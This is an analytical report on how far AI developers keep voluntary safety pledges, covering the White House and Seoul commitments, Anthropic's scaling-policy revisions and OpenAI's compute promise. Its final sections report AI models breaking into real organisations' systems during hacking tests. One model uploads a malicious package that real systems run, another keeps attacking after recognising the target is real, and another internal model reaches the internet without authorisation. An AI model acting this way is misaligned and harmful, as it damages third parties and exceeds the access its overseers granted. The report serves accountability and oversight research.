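A company got a zero on part of the pledge when the team found no public document good enough to show that it was keeping that part, so a company with a zero may still have been keeping it. The companies never promised to publish evidence, except in the commitment on public reporting, and a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them. The White House also asked for the same promise from firms that mostly don't build models and so had little to guard.

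A zero is weaker evidence of a broken promise if companies that keep the promise often don't publish proof. Suppose a regulator starts with a 50% estimate that a company guards its weights well, that 40% of companies that do so publish enough to earn the point, and that none of the others earn it. By Bayes' rule, a zero lowers the estimate to about 38%.

A zero for public reporting is much stronger evidence of a broken promise, because the companies promised to publish. If 95% of the companies that kept this promise would earn the point, a zero lowers the estimated chance that a company kept it from 50% to about 5%. Rewards for reporting weaknesses are similar, since people have to know about a reward to respond to it. So the eight companies with zeros for those rewards probably broke their promise, while the eleven with zeros for weight security may not have. Even OpenAI missed two points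 for public reporting, one on its model's limitations and one on the uses the model is suited to. Unless the scorers read its documents too strictly, those two zeros are stronger evidence of a broken promise than its zero for having no visible programme against insider threats.

The same uncertainty affects the averages. If every company that protected its weights had published proof, the true rate would be 17%. If only one in four had, it would be about 68%. Using these rates as the probability of keeping the commitment in the water utility formula gives yearly chances of harm of about 4.2% and 1.9%. A regulator could learn which rate is closer by looking inside the companies, but not from the published scores.

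Points can also overstate how well a company kept its commitments. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, whether or not they shared anything there. Meta got a point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it.

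### Did the pledge change what companies did?

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a company acted because of its pledge. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies before they signed, or any companies that never signed. Their automated searches went back to the beginning of 2023, so a company could have received credit for something it did months before the first signatures in July. All 16 companies report what their models can do, but a company looking for customers would do that without a pledge.

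The companies that signed first scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. Wang and colleagues favor the explanation that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments, although signing early and joining the forum may instead have made companies more careful. The first group also includes Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have more staff to document their practices than a company like Stability AI.

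A regulator that only wants to know whether a safeguard exists can use the scores without knowing whether the pledge led the company to build it, since the safeguard works the same way in either case. But a legislator choosing between a law and another round of pledges needs to know what companies would have done without the pledge, and nobody has measured that.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, includes the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under that text, each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how the company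 would keep risks below them, and set out what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, the companies promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. They also promised to explain publicly their reasons for any change in approach.

Anyone can check whether a company published a document by a given date. The 16 companies had until 10 February 2025 to publish their frameworks. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reported that ten of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to fulfil at least one component of the promise. It gave six companies an F, and its best grade was a B-, for Anthropic. It considered the thresholds in even OpenAI's and Microsoft's frameworks vague and incomplete.

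Some companies published late. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Ten of the original 16 signatories were on the list, so ten months after the deadline, about 63% had kept their most basic promise. The six missing from the list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu, a Chinese company now called Z.ai.

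Two of the six, IBM and Samsung, had published something. According to an earlier list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarised its existing AI governance but gave no framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. If the regulator counted both documents as safety frameworks, the share of companies that kept the promise would rise by 12 percentage points, to 75%.

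### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can meet the deadline by publishing a framework that commits it to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51%.

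These percentages measure what companies have promised, not how often they keep their promises. A company could score 8% and still keep every commitment in its framework. Doing so would be easy, because most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and a developer that briefly considers a pause and then carries on has kept that promise. The same vagueness makes it hard for an outsider to say that any such promise was broken.

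The frameworks also fall short of the Seoul text in two places where a comparison is possible. Under the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. But all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. The signatories had also promised to explain changes, but Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. The second failure is easier to prove because a reader can compare the old and new versions and look for the reasons.

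### The newest scores

The most recent broad comparison is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F zero.

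The table lists these scores alongside the companies' scores in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and their records on the earlier pledges. A dash means the company had not signed the pledge or the index did not grade the company.

| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Seoul framework published by June 2026 | Index score, July 2025 | Index score, July 2026 |
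|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | Yes | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | – | No | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | – | 0.87 |
| xAI | – | Yes | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | No | – | 0.33 |

The index grades companies against the reviewers' idea of good practice, whatever the companies have promised, so Anthropic's C+ doesn't measure how many of its promises it keeps. Among the nine companies graded, signing a commitment predicts little about how well a company scores. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and came last. Meta refused to sign the European code and came fourth. Alibaba Cloud signed neither and still finished ahead of xAI, which had signed the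 Seoul commitments and the safety chapter of the European code. If anything, the index favours signatories, because some reviewers gave companies credit just for signing.

Two of the 37 indicators also measure a company's relations with the institute. One records whether the company answered the questionnaire, and the other whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A regulator might reasonably leave both out, but this would hardly help the lowest-rated companies, which the reviewers failed in several other areas.

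Changes from year to year also need careful interpretation, because the institute has added companies and indicators since 2025, including indicators on military use and serious incidents. xAI's score fell by almost half, but xAI also left the questionnaire unanswered for the first time, so part of the fall may reflect missing information. Reviewers had other reasons for a low grade, including reports that people used xAI's Grok model to make sexual images of children.

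The evidence is weakest on whether companies follow the frameworks they have published. Two years after the Seoul summit, the index describes those of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. For Anthropic, that description comes from the company's own answer to the questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot check individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. A regulator who used the index to judge whether a developer keeps its commitments would therefore be relying on the developer's own claims.

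### What makes a promise more likely to last?

Vague promises are poor evidence, and all of these groups complain about them. For example, the White House text committed companies to "advancing privacy", but reasonable people could disagree about whether almost any privacy policy does that. A regulator can ask for something easier to measure. "Protect model weights" might become a promise that by 1 March no more than 40 named employees will be able to copy the weights, and that an outside assessor will check the access records every quarter. Wang and colleagues recommend stating in advance what evidence would show that a company has fulfilled a promise, and fitting each promise to the company's type of business.

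It is less clear that precision makes companies keep their word. The promise to reward people for reporting weaknesses is fairly precise, yet it scored 34%. Labelling scored much higher among the companies it applied to, but many of them already followed a shared technical standard for recording where an image came from. Six of the eight sat on the steering committee of the body behind that standard. Companies seem to keep a promise more often when it fits work they are already doing, which would also explain why every one of them reported its models' capabilities.

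The White House set up no system for checking its commitments. When others have asked companies for progress reports, many have answered. MIT Technology Review wrote to the first seven signatories a year after they signed, and six replied. Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, questioned companies that had signed a separate accord on AI and elections, and several provided evidence of progress. But a company with nothing to report has a reason to stay silent, so the replies probably overstate the whole group's progress.

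Public scoring may add some pressure. The group Ranking Digital Rights has graded telecommunications and technology companies since 2015 on how well they respect users' rights. According to a summary by Wang and colleagues, a study of the group's 2018 index found that it gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information. This finding doesn't establish whether the companies then behaved better.

Penalties for AI companies that break their public commitments are too new for anyone to have measured the effects. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The timing suggests the law had some effect, though companies might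 have revised their frameworks anyway as their models improved.

The fine is small. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was spending $1 million on computing about every half hour. The fine also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to make the framework vague, since a company can't violate a promise that it "may consider" something. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

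A legal duty applies whether or not a company has promised anything. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident, but SB 53 requires it to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The regulator then has to judge whether OpenAI will obey the law rather than whether it will keep a promise, and a court can at least interpret the text of the law.

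If a regulator knows only that a developer has signed a public pledge, a defensible starting estimate is a 50% to 65% chance that the developer will keep it. The lower figure is close to the White House average, and the upper one is close to the share of Seoul signatories that eventually published a framework. The estimate should be higher for a promise that also helps sell the product, and lower for one that only costs money. It should also be lower for a promise that the company would have to keep under pressure, because most of the actions behind these figures demanded little of the companies. Neither figure measures whether companies keep the most demanding clause in the Seoul text, the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company can't control. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or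 dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

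## What happens to AI safety promises when they become costly?

The estimate of 50% to 65% comes mostly from promises that require little sacrifice. A developer can publish a safety framework with some staff time, but it could lose its place in the market by keeping a promise to stop training. Promises that require large sacrifices are too rare to average, so a regulator has to trace each one from its original wording to what the developer did. The developer may have kept the promise, kept it late (as some companies did with their Seoul frameworks), narrowed it, changed its meaning, or dropped it.

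| Promise | Key words | Outcome by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023: computing power for research on controlling superintelligence | "20% of the compute we've secured to date" | Rewritten |
| Anthropic, September 2023: stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Levels or ASLs, for more dangerous models | "commitment to follow the ASL scheme" | Kept for level 3 in May 2025, but narrowed the same month |
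| Anthropic, September 2023: stopping if safeguards fall behind | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" | Dropped |
| Anthropic, November 2026: a later start for its next model | "at least six weeks" | Not yet due |

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run their models.

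OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, after both of its leaders had resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. His six sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not respond to him. But Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said under his own name that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In April 2026 Tech Brew cited a finding by The New Yorker that the team got about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Kahn and The New Yorker may have relied on some of the same sources. Even so, a regulator can be fairly confident that the team did not get the promised 20%.

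It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the promise, because nobody had defined it. One of Kahn's sources said the team was never told whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until a large final instalment. On the last reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver. The announcement also said many teams would contribute, so computing power used elsewhere in the company could count if it went to the same problem.

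In the summer of 2024, five senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to meet its 2023 pledge or, failing that, what percentage it was actually spending on safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). According to NDTV (2024), OpenAI replied that it would uphold the promise, which it now described as 20% for safety-related research over several years. Sam Altman then wrote that, "as we said last july", the company was committed to at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company". This misstated the 2023 announcement, which had separated research on superintelligence from OpenAI's existing work on making products like ChatGPT safer. Altman's version lets the product work count, and a company would do much of that work anyway because customers dislike products that misbehave.

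The original promise was also smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company's total was growing. If the total grew tenfold over the four years, the promised amount would be only 2% of it by the end. Executives still preferred to use the chips for other things. Leike blamed a culture in which safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

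### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, contained a much more demanding promise. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more powerful models outstripped its ability to comply with the safeguards for them. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement for the British government, called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

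In May 2025, Anthropic applied the policy's level 3 safeguards even though it did not know whether its models could help people of modest skill make chemical or biological weapons. These safeguards include the biological filters on Amodei's list, which check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop them. Although this is the company's own account, it is the best available example of an earlier commitment leading to a safeguard that costs money.

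In the same month, Anthropic made level 3 easier to reach. Its security standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that people seeking help with a weapon were more likely to get it by tricking a model past its safeguards than by stealing one. This is plausible, but a regulator would want to know whether Anthropic could have met the earlier standard.

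Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pause promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Its main reason was a collective action problem, in which companies acting separately get a worse result than they would by acting together. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in an interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

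Anthropic also cited practical difficulties. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high. Laboratory studies might have settled the matter, but more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some of the safeguards for later models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

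This last reason undermines the original promise. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not comply with its safeguards, then dropped the promise partly because it expected that it could not. By its own account, the situation in which it would pause while less careful rivals continued had "not yet arisen".

Some promises to delay remain in an appendix, and they depend on what competitors are doing. They apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no one else soon will, it promises to delay as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe, Anthropic promises to match them, and to delay until it does. But Anthropic does not promise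 to delay if a careless rival is level or ahead, which is when a delay would hurt it most.

Anthropic retained some unconditional promises. It says it will maintain or improve its level 3 protections against biological and chemical misuse, and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomed the reports but noted that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It concluded that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow, but raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse. From a regulator's point of view, it is right about honesty, because readers of version 3.0 know not to count on a pause when a rival is ahead, while OpenAI's 2023 announcement gave no comparable warning that the team might not get its chips.

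### A separate document for the law

Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to serve as the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, rather than submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. It said it wanted to keep the voluntary policy focused on its most central measures and deal with legal obligations elsewhere.

Nathan Calvin was referring to this document when he objected that Anthropic set no binding limits on its internal use of models. He called the document weaker than the voluntary policy. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in thezvi that Anthropic had shown it would make one submission for the law and a different one "for real". Amodei again argued in the company's defence that it needs flexibility.

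The voluntary policy does cover some internal use. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's risk reports must include any internal model that it uses for large-scale research without human direction. If Calvin is right, Anthropic has made its promise about internal use only in a policy it can rewrite, and is not bound on internal use by the document that California could fine it for violating. Anthropic has not broken a promise here. A cautious lawyer would draft any enforceable document narrowly, even for a company that intended to do much more. A regulator can therefore learn little about Anthropic's intentions from the difference between the two documents, but a lot about which of its promises a court could enforce.

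### Restraint that nobody had promised

Developers have also held back when it was expensive, but this is evidence that promises work only if an earlier promise caused the restraint. If an incident or outside pressure caused it, the regulator has instead learned how the company reacts to those.

Anthropic began delaying the general release of Mythos in February 2026, the same month it dropped its pause promise, and Amodei says the company lost part of its lead as a result. By his account in thezvi, selected partners used the models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems while Anthropic waited until it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. The published policy does not seem to have required the delay, since its danger thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Amodei did not mention an incident that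 prompted the delay either. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic was alarmed by what the models could do and had enough of a lead to wait.

The delay of the first Claude followed a similar course. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay lasted roughly six months and that Anthropic had been unsure of the model's safety.

OpenAI's pauses had more obvious causes. According to Fortune, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused training for two weeks, and it announced new security protocols, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The September pause came after an internal model accessed the internet without authorisation. In both cases OpenAI acted after something had already gone wrong, so in the water utility example, this kind of restraint might protect the second town but not the first.

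The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for OpenAI. On 28 September the company halted the model's rollout because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to balance what the model could do against its unauthorised behaviour. The company acted before customers had the model, but at the end of a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations. Another incident would have been very bad for business, so a company that cared only about money might have made the same decision.

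Anthropic's delay of pre-training has the least certain cause. Amodei says that no incident prompted it. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has built restricted computing clusters where its most sensitive models are harder to steal. Those are substantial measures, but there was also plenty of outside pressure. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Congress was about to change hands. The delay was also useful in argument, since the leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI cited their own voluntary pauses when they asked for stricter rules (Grande, 2026).

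Outsiders can't readily measure what the delay cost Anthropic. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay. The rise suggests that investors did not regard six weeks as a serious loss, though one day's price is weak evidence and his essay contained much else that might have pleased them. A better test will come in January, because Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety. A regulator could ask Anthropic now what progress would satisfy him, then compare the answer with what the company does.

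It is welcome when a developer slows down without having promised to, but nobody can plan around it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, made this complaint to Fortune (2026) after Anthropic temporarily slowed down in the summer. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### How can a regulator tell a revision from a broken promise?

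Developers reply that changing a policy in light of experience is different from breaking it. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky compared safety frameworks to early versions of a product, released quickly and then improved. He thought critics should worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they eventually answer the questions they left open. After joining Anthropic, he defended version 3.0 of its policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that it had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

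This answers the charge of deceit well, at least for people who read the small print. Some revisions are also sensible. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter one had forced staff to put frequent tests ahead of better ones. A regulator that treated every such change as a broken promise would encourage developers to keep bad tests or to promise nothing.

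If a company can change any promise whenever it likes, outsiders need a way to tell whether a change improves the promise or withdraws it. Anthropic, for example, had issued its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. One test is to list the developer's reasons for a change and cross out those that concern cost, competitors or politics. The change is a revision if the remaining reasons would still justify it, and a withdrawal if they wouldn't.

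The longer interval between evaluations and the narrower security standard of May 2025 both pass this test, though the timing of the security change justifies a closer look at its reasoning. Dropping the promise to pause fails. Setting aside competitors and politics, Anthropic's remaining reasons are that the tests are ambiguous and that the safeguards may be impossible to build. Ambiguity is a reason to improve the tests, and Anthropic's practice when in doubt had been to apply the stricter safeguards. The promise to pause was meant for cases where the safeguards couldn't be built. OpenAI's change to its compute pledge also fails, because Altman presented the new version as what the company had said all along and so gave no reasons for a change.

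Anthropic could object that the test is unfair because its argument about competitors is also an argument about safety. It believes that pausing alone could make the world more dangerous, and it may be right. But it already had competitors when it made the promise in September 2023, so it could have made the same argument then. Even if withdrawing the promise was wise, the regulator still has to lower its estimate that Anthropic will pause, since a missing safeguard gives no protection, whatever the reason for its absence.

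Developers can usually find a technical reason for a change they want for other reasons, so it also helps to look at a series of revisions. If a company is following the evidence, some of its changes should make its current work harder. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic both tightened and loosened its policy. It mostly added new reports and danger thresholds for future models, and mostly cut requirements that already applied or soon would. A regulator could discourage this by requiring developers to publish their reasons well before a change takes effect, and by holding any model already in training to the old version.

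### The keep probability under pressure

A handful of cases from two companies are too few to establish a new base rate. They were also included because they made the news. Journalists rarely report that a company has kept a promise, and they learn that one was quietly broken only if somebody tells them, as Kahn's sources did. These cases could therefore make developers look either worse or better than they are.

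A company's average record can mislead. Suppose a developer promises to restrict its models' advanced hacking functions to vetted customers. It keeps the promise for nine models in a row, while no rival offers anything better. Just before the tenth, a rival releases a stronger model without restrictions, and the chance that the developer keeps its promise falls to 20%. Across all ten models, the chance of keeping the promise averages 92%, but if only the tenth can reach the water utility's pumps, the 20% is the figure that matters. With the earlier invented figures for attacks and safeguards, a regulator using 92% would estimate the yearly chance of harm at about 0.9%, when it is actually 4.1%.

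Dangerous models tend to arrive when safety promises are expensive to keep, so the average rate at which companies keep their promises is not enough to predict what they will do in those cases. A promise to pause applies only when a model is dangerous and its safeguards aren't ready, and such a model is likely to be among the most valuable a company has ever built. Its competitors may also be close to making the same advance.

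The evidence that promises are weakest when a competitor is ahead comes mainly from what companies have written and said. In none of these cases was a developer clearly behind when it had to decide whether to keep a promise that had become hard to keep. The closest to a counterexample is OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra when, by Amodei's estimate, its rivals were only months away. Anthropic's delay of pre-training also shows that a company may slow down alone after giving up its promise to do so. But six weeks is a limited delay, and a regulator cannot infer from either decision what the company would do if it had to stop for a year while a rival carried on.

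The regulator should therefore estimate separately how likely each promise is to be kept. Anthropic's biological filters have lasted for a year and a half despite customer complaints, and the company says it will keep them whatever its rivals do, so an estimate above the 50% to 65% range is reasonable. The estimate for an open-ended pause while a careless rival is ahead should be well below 50% for any developer, and Anthropic no longer makes that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. If they meant it, a rule that also bound their rivals would make either company more likely to keep its promise than another promise would.

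## How accurate is what developers tell legislators and regulators?

Legislators and regulators often learn what has happened inside a developer only from the developer itself. Its statements can mislead without containing a lie. The company may leave out something important, report it late, describe it in the most flattering terms that fit the facts, or make a promise with a condition that listeners overlook. It may also be mistaken, or contradict an earlier statement because it has changed its mind. These cases call for different responses, so a regulator needs to work out which one it faces.

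### OpenAI's three positions on binding rules

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most capable models through an agency that could revoke licences. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI, and he asked for a single light-touch federal framework. On 9 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory federal rules. NDTV reported that he wanted common testing standards, independent assessment of the most advanced models, tougher cybersecurity and compulsory reporting of serious incidents, all before Congress adjourned in December. OpenAI also endorsed four Californian bills, some of which it had lobbied against.

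These statements were requests and opinions about laws, so none of them was false. Altman spoke under oath in 2023, but the oath didn't oblige him to keep the same opinion. His 2023 and 2025 positions do conflict, since a licence is a form of government approval. Lehane's proposal conflicts less clearly with Altman's 2025 position, because an independent assessor need not have the power to block a release. The reversal on state regulation is clearer, since OpenAI had opposed separate state rules and asked Congress to act instead, but later backed state bills.

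The change in September has two obvious explanations. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, which is a good reason to reconsider voluntary commitments. Members of Congress had also started to talk about drafting rules, and a company that expects a law has a reason to help write it. Either explanation would account for the announcement, so the announcement isn't evidence for one over the other. OpenAI's later lobbying might be, particularly any amendments it seeks to the four bills. A legislator could ask the company for a dated list of every position it has taken on AI bills, whether in public or in private.

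OpenAI acknowledged that it had previously declined to endorse some of these measures, which is more candid than Altman's account of the computing pledge. But its first position lasted at most two years and its second at most sixteen months. A legislator who starts drafting a bill today can't assume OpenAI will still support it when it comes to a vote.

### Anthropic's letter about its models' break-ins

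Anthropic's case involves statements of fact. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. In each test, the model had to find secret information on another machine. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it.

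Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test. Anthropic argued that the models had mostly believed they were attacking a simulation, but it also disclosed that one of them, Opus 4.7, had continued after recognising that its target was real.

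On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar (2026) and 21 other members of Congress sent Anthropic 17 questions. In the sixteenth, they asked whether the company had any evidence of what the models believed besides the reasoning the models had written down as they worked. The published evidence seemed to consist of that reasoning, and Anthropic's own researchers had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour.

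Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", apparently in its reply of 24 August. Nathan Calvin included this line in his list of complaints, as thezvi reported. A week after that reply, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems. The models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they had been willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

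On 9 September Anthropic published a longer assessment and conceded that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". By then its staff had tested the belief by restarting Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and editing the evidence it saw to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but generally attacked anyway, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding context, were much more likely to identify the system as real.

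| Anthropic's earlier claim | What its later work found | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The earliest incident was in April 2026 | An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems in January | False, apparently by mistake |
| The models mostly believed that they were in a simulation | Mythos 5's behaviour barely changed when staff made the real internet more obvious | Overstated |
| The newest of the three models stopped once it realised that its target was real | In most reruns, the same model continued the attack | True but incomplete |
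| Safeguards on released models would have prevented the behaviour | The cyber filters on Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the original incidents | Supported, but only by Anthropic's own tests |

The sentence about misaligned goals is harder to classify. The half about goals may well be true, because a model with misaligned goals would be pursuing aims of its own, and Anthropic's September assessment still found no aims beyond the assigned task. But the members of Congress wanted to know whether the models would do harm that they ought to refuse to do, and Anthropic now says the models were misaligned in that respect. The half about misconfiguration is also partly right. The incidents would not have happened if the tests had been sealed off from the internet, or if the models had stopped at the first signs of a real target, but the letter presented only the misconfiguration as the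 explanation.

It is unclear whether the correction was a sincere change of mind. Anthropic blames its early overconfidence on the wish to disclose quickly. That is a fair excuse for an announcement made six days after it found the incidents, but a weaker one for a letter written 25 days later, after the members had pointed out the gap in the evidence. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that the reply described follow-up experiments but included very little about their results. Anthropic may have obtained the decisive results in the following week, or the people who wrote to Congress may not have talked enough to the people running the experiments. A regulator could find out by asking when each result arrived and who approved the letter. Amodei has since agreed that the letter could have been handled better.

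Casar also pointed out that Anthropic had not told the members how often in the past year its internally used models had acted outside their permitted environments, or which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Nor had it fully answered whether the three incidents were the only ones. The January incident was another. It was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic's first search had missed and that its staff found in August while gathering material for METR. It is unclear whether anyone at Anthropic knew of this incident when the company sent its reply on 24 August.

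Rep. Greg Casar was also dissatisfied with OpenAI's answers to a parallel set of questions. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), he criticised the limited scope of the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's refusal to release its logs. He also asked what had happened to the credentials and data that OpenAI's models took.

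Anthropic has since searched more widely. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing as serious. Ecologists use a simple formula to estimate an animal population from two independent searches, and it applies here too:

estimated total = (found by first search × found by second search) ÷ found by both

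The first search found three incidents, and the second found four, including all three from the first. If the searches were independent, the estimated total would be 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which would suggest that none were missed. They were not independent, because Anthropic ran both, relied on AI for both, and knew what the incidents looked like by the time of the second. Both searches could have missed any type of incident that AI reviewers tend to overlook. An outsider using different methods would provide a better check.

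### When did the company know?

Anthropic found the first three incidents on 24 July, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. This quick disclosure is evidence of candour. But the April break-in had gone unnoticed for about three months and the January one for about seven, and Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July. Such late detection is evidence of weak monitoring, and the quick disclosure should not lead a regulator to excuse it.

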